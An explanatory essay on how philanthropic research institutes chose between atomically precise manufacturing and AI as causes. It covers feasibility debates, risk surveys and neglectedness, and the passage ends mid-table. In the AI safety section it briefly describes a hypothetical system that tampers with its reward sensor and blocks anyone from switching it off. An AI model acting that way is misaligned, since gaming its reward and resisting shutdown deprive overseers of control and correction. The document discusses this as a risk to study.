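# How nonprofit research institutes choose which emerging technologies to make safe

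## What these institutes are and what they have to decide

Some nonprofit research institutes and private funders work on emerging technologies, which people have proposed or begun to develop but whose effects are still uncertain. They pick a technology early, sometimes decades before it could do much harm, and try to make it turn out well. They pay for research, hold conferences, award prizes and advise governments. They are much smaller than the companies and governments that build technology, so their choice of what to work on matters a great deal.

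It can be hard to tell from the outside why an institute chooses one technology over another. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, briefly studied the risks of two. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) looked at whether machines that build objects molecule by molecule could cause a catastrophe, and *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was a similar study of AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced, in an essay also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the organisation would make AI a major priority. It did not do the same for atomically precise manufacturing. Yet the staff thought that either technology might pose a global catastrophic risk, a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction, and that philanthropists were paying little attention to either one. Neither technology yet existed in the form that worried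 them, so danger and neglect alone cannot explain why Open Philanthropy prioritised only AI.

### Institutes, grantmakers and donors

An institute does research itself or brings researchers together. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to support the development of nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to work on AI. As in these cases, people set up an institute because they already care about a technology, then hire and attract others who do too. An institute that later switches to another technology must also change much of its community.

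The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, had a wider choice because its brief was the whole long-term future. Anders Sandberg (2024), whose insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is by his own account neither unbiased nor complete, recalls that the staff argued from early on about how to set priorities and wanted to work where their own marginal benefit was greatest. In practice they spent the first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was paying them to study. Around 2010 they concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks, and they changed their focus. The move to AI was also partly accidental. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*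 (2014).

A lack of money limited even this institute's choice of topics. For several years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and according to Sandberg they sometimes had to take on less relevant topics to pay the bills. An institute's list of projects is therefore an imperfect guide to what its staff think is most important.

A grantmaker chooses work for others to do and pays for it. Its staff can weigh nanotechnology against pandemics or malaria without putting their own careers as nanotechnologists at stake. Open Philanthropy is the main example here. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient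 Giving (2025) explained the change as part of a plan to serve many donors besides Good Ventures. The organisation is large by the standards of this field: Coefficient Giving has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, most of it to causes other than emerging technology. (Strictly speaking it is a limited liability company with nonprofit affiliates.)

A grantmaker has no researchers of its own, so it depends on finding people who want to do the work. Open Philanthropy faced this problem in early 2015 with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its staff found the subject promising, but so few groups worked on it that anyone they hired might first have to persuade researchers to take an interest, and they were unsure whether that would be wise. Field-building means paying for the people, meetings, positions and institutions that let a small research area grow,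 and it can be most of a grantmaker's work on a new technology.

A donor who funds a grantmaker can follow a personal conviction without having to justify it to anybody. Cari Tuna left journalism in 2010 to give away most of the couple's wealth. People often advised her to support causes she felt connected to, she told the Associated Press in an interview that The Independent ran as *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. She thought philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities if every major donor did that, so she paid a staff to compare causes, though choosing that method was also a matter of personal conviction.

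Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, settled on his cause more directly. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, the moderator, Nathan Labenz, recalled hearing Tallinn say, soon after his involvement with Skype ended, that he was trying to figure out what to do next. Tallinn went on to fund work on AI and other threats to human survival. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

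The Survival and Flourishing Fund is somewhere between a donor and a grantmaker. Its staff, who call it a "virtual fund", collect applications, and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants. Tallinn's published priorities guide the assessors, who may depart from them. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Tallinn. Its main 2026 round totaled $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range. By then, Moskovitz was a second source of money.

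| Body | Founded | Main sources of money | Chosen technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Donations and grants | Molecular nanotechnology first; now also AI, computer security, neurotechnology and longevity biotechnology |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Brian and Sabine Atkins at first; later Open Philanthropy and others | AI |
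| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | The philanthropist James Martin at first; later research grants and private donors | Human enhancement first; then chiefly AI, with work on biological risk |
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Grants since 2014; independent since 2017 | Good Ventures; more outside donors since 2024 | AI and biotechnology, alongside causes such as global health and farm animal welfare |
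| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | Jaan Tallinn; also Dustin Moskovitz in 2026 | Mostly AI |

These bodies are less separate than they look in the table. Daniel Dewey worked on AI safety at FHI and then full-time on AI at Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the 2015 nanotechnology study, had worked with Drexler at FHI, which Open Philanthropy disclosed on the study's page. Andrew Critch, who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, had been a research fellow at MIRI.

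Funding connects these institutes in similar ways. MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund assessors recommended at least $820,000 for Foresight in 2026. Many of the people involved also belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. So when several of these organizations choose AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

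### Nanotechnology, cryptography and AI safety

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects with machines that place molecules precisely. Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to the study of very small structures and materials, which has little to do with his proposal. The more carefully defined version of the proposal is called atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler described it to Open Philanthropy staff as a factory that could fit on a desk. Arrays of tiny devices inside it would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, guide them into position and assemble an object from a data file, much as a 3D printer does. He calculated that it could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

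It could also build more factories like itself, which is the source of much of the worry. A small group with one factory and cheap materials might make weapons in large numbers. A better-known fear is "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the living world, though Drexler holds that this could happen only if somebody deliberately designed it. Nobody has built such a factory, and scientists have not agreed on whether anybody could.

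Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, check who sent it and detect whether anyone has altered it. For most of its history, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. In the 1970s researchers found ways for strangers to do so over an open line, and later versions of those methods now protect bank payments, private messages and software updates. These methods work only as long as an attacker cannot finish certain calculations in a useful amount of time, so a mathematical discovery or a new kind of computer can break them.

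Institutes can treat cryptography as something to protect or as a tool for making other technologies safer. People fear what nanotechnology and AI might do, but with cryptography they mostly fear losing it, because a government restricts it or someone learns to break it. As a tool, cryptography can receive money from an institute that has chosen to work on AI. The Foresight Institute supports researchers who apply cryptography and computer security to cooperation among people and, eventually, AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* include a 2024 round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices attached to AI chips that would let outsiders verify or limit how the owner uses the chips. In 2026 the fund's assessors recommended nearly $600,000 for TamperSec, a company working on hardware security for the same sort of checking and for protecting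 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies the weights has the model.

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Karnofsky concentrated on misuse, in which a terrorist or an authoritarian ruler uses a powerful system to do damage, and accidents, in which a system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. He illustrated accidents with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A much more capable system operating outside a game might find that it could get the highest reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. This would formally solve the problem its designers set, but it is very unlikely to be what they wanted.

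Karnofsky was concerned about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think that the systems of 2016 posed these risks. By late 2025, Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to the field, and the Associated Press was describing AI's effects as "very tangible". An institute that chose AI in 2000 was betting on a distant prospect, much as Foresight had done with nanotechnology, but only AI has since become an industry.

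### The questions behind a choice

Open Philanthropy compared causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving still uses. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives relative to its importance. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. The wording has varied. Open Philanthropy considered attention from others generally, and from major philanthropists in particular, while Coefficient Giving now defines neglectedness by philanthropic money alone. The difference could matter a lot for a technology that companies or governments already spend heavily on.

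The criteria work best on an existing problem that someone has measured. Coefficient Giving uses lead poisoning as its example. The problem is important because lead contributes to about a million deaths a year. It was also neglected. Before the organisation helped to launch a dedicated fund, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. And it appears tractable, since a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30% after the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric.

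When a technology hasn't been built, there are no deaths to count and no follow-up studies to read, so institutes have to estimate its harm from arguments about what it could do. They also have to guess whether work done now will still be relevant when the technology arrives. Two careful people can therefore apply the same criteria to the same technology and disagree. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less useful for goals such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, so its staff rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking for those goals.

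The criteria also leave some matters open, such as whether to speed up a technology or hold it back. The list below covers more of what an institute has to decide. Few institutes have made these decisions in this order, and Foresight's founders had settled on their technology before they started the institute.

1. **Is the technology possible, and how dangerous would it be?** A wrong answer can mean decades spent guarding against nothing, or a real danger that nobody prepared for.
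2. **How much work on its safety do others already do?** Spending on a technology can be enormous while hardly anyone studies its risks.
3. **Does it deserve money and staff more than the alternatives do?** What counts is the marginal return, the good that the next dollar or the next researcher would do, as opposed to the average one.
4. **Should the body advance the technology, slow it or steer it?** Foresight has promoted nanotechnology since 1986, while MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the problem of aligning it with human aims.
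5. **By what means?** The body might fund laboratories, award prizes, press for laws, or speed up some other technology that offers protection.
6. **When should it review the choice, and when should it leave?** Open Philanthropy planned to revisit its focus areas periodically and either expand them, spin them off or wind them down.

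## Judging whether a technology is possible and how dangerous it would be

A grantmaker has to make this judgment even when nobody on its staff is an expert in the technology. Open Philanthropy's 2015 study of atomically precise manufacturing is a good example of how to do this. It was a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helps the staff decide whether a subject deserves more research. Between August 2014 and January 2015, the staff interviewed five people, read documents that Drexler gave them and listened to three audiobooks. They asked what informed people believed and where those people disagreed. They did not try to work out for themselves whether the physics was right, which they thought would take much more work.

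Two of the five interviewees, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, advocated the idea. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty were sceptics. The fifth, Adam Marblestone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The finished page leans towards Drexler's view, as the staff acknowledged, because he had done so much of the field's work and few other nanoscientists knew it well. Beckstead had disclosed his earlier work with Drexler, but that does not remove a possible bias, and five interviews are too few to offset it.

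### What the five interviews established

The staff first narrowed the question to the desktop factory. They set aside nanotechnology in the ordinary sense, such as carbon nanotubes, because they knew of no argument that it could cause a global catastrophe. They also set aside the "assemblers" of *Engines of Creation*, mobile devices that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, because Drexler himself thought his analysis of them was less certain.

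According to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), each of the factory's tiny devices would carry out more than a million operations per second to finish the one-kilogram object in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At one atom per operation and a million operations per second, each device would place 10¹⁰ atoms in that time, so the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices running in parallel, or fewer if they handled larger pieces. Either way, moving a few atoms with a microscope demonstrates only a very small part of the proposal.

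The interviewees described two routes to the factory. The "soft" route uses biological molecules that arrange themselves into a desired shape, as strands of DNA do in DNA origami. Drexler imagined using such molecules to build a kind of 3D printer that works in liquid and is accurate to about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. Engineers would use it to make stiffer and more precise machines, and eventually the dry factory. The "hard" route starts from scanning probe microscopes, whose sharp tips can pick up and place single atoms. IBM researchers once spelled out the company's name this way.

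Drexler, Jones and Marblestone thought the soft route more promising, while Moriarty preferred the hard one. But Drexler and Jones disagreed about where the soft route could lead. Drexler's plan requires getting from soft machines to hard ones, which Jones doubted anyone could do, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

The main finding on feasibility was that the interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials, but Drexler also proposed only a limited range, and the staff could not tell how much the two men disagreed. The staff were also unclear about which features each interviewee considered realistic, such as the speed of the factory or its ability to copy itself. This is a serious gap, because the danger comes from those features.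 A slow factory that could make only a few materials and could not copy itself would not be much of a threat.

Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might arrive within a decade if there was substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. More than a decade has passed without such a factory, but the forecast was conditional and the condition was never met. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes relatively little investment in the technology. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still in its early stages, with scaling up from tiny structures to large ones as a major barrier.

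Perhaps the most useful finding for a funder was that the interviewees thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise somebody who was watching the field closely. If so, a funder can spend its money on something else and return when there are signs of progress. The exception was a secret government programme, and the interviewees disagreed about how plausible that was. In GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix estimated that such a programme might take as little as ten years and give no warning. He pointed out that a government could hire less prominent physicists and chemists, so observers would not see leading ones stop publishing.

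### Weapons, arms races and grey goo

Open Philanthropy's staff considered several dangers, which depend on different assumptions. The most direct was that terrorists and others could mass-produce weapons cheaply. Phoenix gave the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and so becomes about a billion factories in a month, because the number doubles thirty times. The staff guessed that new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. Phoenix also mentioned mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance.

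An arms race could be dangerous even if no terrorist ever obtained a factory. When weapons production grows exponentially, a country with a modest lead might soon have a decisive one. Its rivals could foresee this and attack first, or try to impose intrusive surveillance. Phoenix thought such weapons would make attack much easier than defense and would change too quickly for countries to rely on deterrence. This danger depends on what governments expect, so it could arise before anyone had a working factory.

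Grey goo contributed least to the case for concern. To build it, someone would have to fit a factory, a computer and a system for harvesting and processing raw material into a mobile machine too small to clean up easily. Phoenix saw no practical purpose in this, though he thought somebody would probably try it eventually. He and Drexler expected other dangers to be more likely and to come sooner, and Jones and Marblestone considered grey goo distant and perhaps unlikely. The staff were unsure whether it was possible. A convincing argument against grey goo would therefore do little to weaken the worries about weapons.

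### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanorobots were impossible. Drexler objected, and in 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between them. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley also feared that nanotechnology would lose public support if people talked about its dangers.

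Smalley's original argument assumed that a machine could control a reaction only by gripping every atom that took part. The machine would need many fingers, and since these would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together, and the atoms inside a molecule stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Smalley replied that larger building blocks would need even more fingers. Drexler had the stronger case on this point, because Smalley's reply repeats the assumption that Drexler had rejected, and chemists join molecules every day without gripping their atoms.

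Drexler had compared his machines to enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules in living cells that speed up reactions and build proteins. Smalley then pointed out that these molecules work in water, where they cannot make anything that water would damage. Biology has never produced steel or a crystal of silicon. So Drexler's machines would either work in water and be very limited, or work without it and depend on chemistry that nobody knew how to do.

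Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, instead of random motion in a liquid. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, some of them by depositing vapour on a surface. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which he said he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The claim about water was too strong, but Drexler still had to show that dry machines could build the particular structures a factory needs, which the example of diamond films does not do.

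In his last letter, Smalley made a more abstract argument. An atom's position is given by three numbers, so a reaction among 20 atoms moves through a space of 60 dimensions. Only a few paths through that space lead to the desired product. A robot arm moves in only a few directions, so Smalley thought it could not steer the atoms along the right path. He expected that pushing two molecules together would cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one.

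Jones, himself a sceptic about Drexler's plans, explained the flaw in this argument in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines (MNT is molecular nanotechnology). If a reaction needed something to steer its atoms, ordinary chemistry would be impossible, because nothing steers the atoms in a chemist's flask. Jones compared the energy of the atoms to height in a landscape. The starting molecules lie in one deep valley and the product in another, with a mountain pass between them. Every other route is much higher, so the atoms almost always cross by the pass without being steered. Fixing one of the molecules to a surface should make the reaction simpler, because it leaves the atoms fewer ways to move.

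He also cited an experiment by Hla and colleagues, who used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring together fragments of two iodobenzene molecules and join them into biphenyl. They worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and had to use the tip to add and remove electrons as well as to push the fragments. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that such assembly is impossible in general, but it is still far from factory production.

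Smalley briefly raised a better objection. Drexler had written that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the engineer should change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". Drexler replied that, by his calculation, mechanical positioning would be about as reliable as the switches in a computer if the molecules were well chosen. Neither man had experiments that could show how long the list was. The correspondence ended there, although the technical dispute should have continued on this question.

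Both drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, when it showed only that nobody yet knew how to do it. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but this is not very reassuring because so few scientists had examined it closely. Smalley's conclusion about self-replication was also broader than his argument. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle observed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the finger problems are objections to assembling things by mechanically positioning molecules, not to self-replication itself.

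### Two official verdicts

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at one of their workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, in 2004, found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry.

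Open Philanthropy's staff found that only two pages of the Royal Society's report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They also seemed to be about the older idea of assemblers. As for the literature, Drexler had listed several of his journal papers in his open letter, including one from 1995 in the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions*. These were theoretical, and the Royal Society may have wanted experiments. If so, it was right that there were hardly any, but a lack of experiments on a machine that nobody is trying to build is weak evidence that the machine is impossible.

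The US National Academy of Sciences gave the question more attention because Congress had asked it about self-assembly, in which molecules come together without a machine to place them. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and reported in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee concluded that self-assembly was feasible for materials and devices of moderate complexity, but that more complex products would be difficult to make this way because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors.

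If each part of a product has a small chance *p* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* parts are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). With an error rate of one in a million, a product with a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and conventional factories get around this by checking, sorting and repairing as they go, and Drexler's factory would have to do the same.

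The committee then went beyond the question and considered Drexler's proposal. It identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but would not rely on them to predict what the factories he proposed could do. The tools for building them did not exist, and people can show that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee said the speed, error rates and efficiency of the eventual systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the proposal to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. Rockets did reach space, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not indicate whether Drexler's factories will be built.

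The National Academies nanotechnology report recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as encouragement. That is fair, though a committee that doubted molecular manufacturing would also have wanted experiments.

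### What an outsider can conclude

The staff of an institute often cannot settle such a dispute, but they can check whether a critic is attacking the current proposal or an older one. They can also check whether an objection would rule out something that plainly exists, which is how Jones rebutted Smalley's argument about paths. Jones's point is somewhat more credible because he made it against his own side, whereas Drexler and Smalley both had a stake in the answer. Drexler was the chairman of the Foresight Institute, and Smalley was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme that he thought Drexler's warnings might harm.

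The same test works on arguments in favour. Drexler's supporters often argue that molecular machines must be possible because living cells are full of them. One speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005), the record of a debate at the University of Nottingham, gave a good reply, accepting that biology proves some radical form of nanotechnology is possible but denying that it proves Drexler's is. The machines in cells are not really mechanical in the way Drexler's are. An advocate who argues from cells to a desktop factory has skipped the step that Jones doubted.

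An outsider can reasonably conclude that nobody has shown atomically precise manufacturing to be impossible, but this does not show that it is possible or likely. Smalley's two main arguments failed, which removes some reasons for doubt without giving any reason to think the technology would work. Because they failed, his Nobel Prize should not decide the question. Counting experts cannot settle it either, because few have studied the proposal and those few mean different things by it.

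Still, if the interviewees were right that the technology was probably far off and would give plenty of warning, an institute could wait without knowing whether the factory was possible. Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated possibility and timing separately. 80,000 Hours reports his guesses of a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle and a 4–5% chance that it will arrive by 2040. He stressed that the second guess was unstable. But somebody who disagrees with one of his numbers can change it and see what follows, which is harder to do with a general statement that the technology is speculative.

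### A survey at a conference

Guesses of this kind go back some way. In July 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford and asked the participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
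|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

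Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, and each as five times more likely to do so than nuclear war. They thought nanotechnology weapons were much more likely than AI to kill at least a million people. The typical respondent seems to have thought of nanotechnology as a weapon that could do damage on many scales. The estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster of that size to kill everyone.

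These numbers are only rough estimates, because the survey was informal and the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a question breaks a danger down into parts, and of the availability heuristic, by which people overrate whatever comes easily to mind. Respondents gave nanotechnology weapons a higher chance of causing extinction than all wars combined, which is consistent only if they expected much of the killing to happen outside war.

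### How later estimates treated the two technologies

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other disaster from which humanity could never recover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's total. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces other estimates from his table, including about 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The table no longer lists nanotechnology separately, though it had tied with AI twelve years earlier.

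These were one man's judgments, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were specialists in particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. They exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for arguing persuasively. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups differed most on extinction caused by AI, where the AI specialists' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

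In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that specialists and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds over months of discussion. They thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed. Selection is also a problem, because about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

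By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the specialists' better AI forecasts are little evidence that they were right about extinction. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue.

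Later surveys have concentrated on AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Its survey found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. This correlation doesn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn about it.

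In May and June 2026, the same panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for catastrophes from all causes, including AI, was 15%.

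| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5% for weapons |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | No separate estimate |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (AI specialists), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Not a main topic |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | Outside its subject |

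The table does not show that AI became steadily more alarming or that nanotechnology became safe. Its estimates cover different outcomes and come from different people. Later researchers mostly stopped asking about nanotechnology, so the empty cells mark missing estimates rather than low ones. They may have had good reasons to stop, such as the lack of progress towards a factory.

### What the numbers are good for

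Estimates like these are most reliable for comparing risks within a single survey, because the same people answered the same question about each risk. The 2008 survey is decent evidence that people who had thought about both technologies considered them about equally threatening to human survival. If so, the later preference for AI needs some other explanation, such as timing or the availability of useful work.

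An institute can also check whether its decision would change across the range of estimates. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction corresponds to 240 million expected deaths, and 0.38% to about 30 million. Either is large enough to justify serious study, and both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. But the full range is much wider. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that, after leaving out seven people, the tournament's estimates for AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. One in a million corresponds to about 8,000 expected deaths, and at that level a funder might well prefer to fund work on malaria.

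An institute can also use conditional estimates, like those of the 2026 panel, to decide which development to watch. An expert who gives 2% in one case and 10% in the other thinks the pace of AI matters a good deal, and people can observe that pace before a catastrophe happens.

A cost-effectiveness calculation that relies on a single median estimate is still hard to trust, because the wording of the question can change the estimate enormously. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and when they asked for odds instead of percentages, the median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. Specialists probably have firmer opinions than the public does, but nobody has shown how much firmer.

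## Measuring how neglected a technology's safety is

Once an institute's staff think a technology may be dangerous, they need to know how much other people already do to make it safe. They can count the money spent on its safety, the people who work on its safety full-time, or the papers those people publish. Counting is fairly easy once they decide what to include, but two sensible people can decide this differently and get totals that differ by a factor of ten.

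### The nanotechnology budget

In 2015, the US federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's research programme, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler had proposed. Some researchers were doing related work for other reasons, and a few small nonprofits worked on it explicitly. Of these, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

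The federal budget was more than 1,800 times Foresight's revenue, but neither figure measures spending on safety. Foresight both promoted nanotechnology and studied its dangers. Some academics worked on the ethics and law of nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy heard that little of this work concerned atomically precise manufacturing. Spending specifically on making Drexler's factories safe was probably well under a million dollars a year.

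Coefficient Giving now counts only philanthropic money, so it would leave out the $1.5 billion. That is correct here because the government was paying for something else, but the same method would overstate how neglected a problem is if government scientists were already solving it.

### An audit of risk research

Even for ordinary nanotechnology, such as tiny particles in sunscreens and coatings, people disagreed about how much the government spent on safety. The National Nanotechnology Initiative put the figure for 2006 at $68 million and published a list of 246 relevant projects, but did not give each project's budget or grade its relevance. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts had launched in 2005, reassessed the list. Andrew Maynard (2008), the project's chief science adviser, presented the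 results to a congressional committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*.

The auditors read each project's published abstract, graded its relevance to risk on a four-level scale, and looked for its budget in public sources. Highly relevant research was specifically about risks, such as the toxicity of a particular nanomaterial. Substantially relevant research had another purpose but clearly helped in understanding risks, as a new measuring instrument might. The other two grades were for research with some relevance and with marginal relevance. Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, and they cost about $13 million, or roughly 1% of the government's nanotechnology research budget.

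The auditors also had their own inventory, which included projects that the government had missed. One year's spending therefore had at least six totals:

| What the total includes | Spending in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the government's list | $12.8 million |
| Highly relevant projects in the auditors' fuller inventory | $20.4 million |
| Highly or substantially relevant projects on the government's list | $28.9 million |
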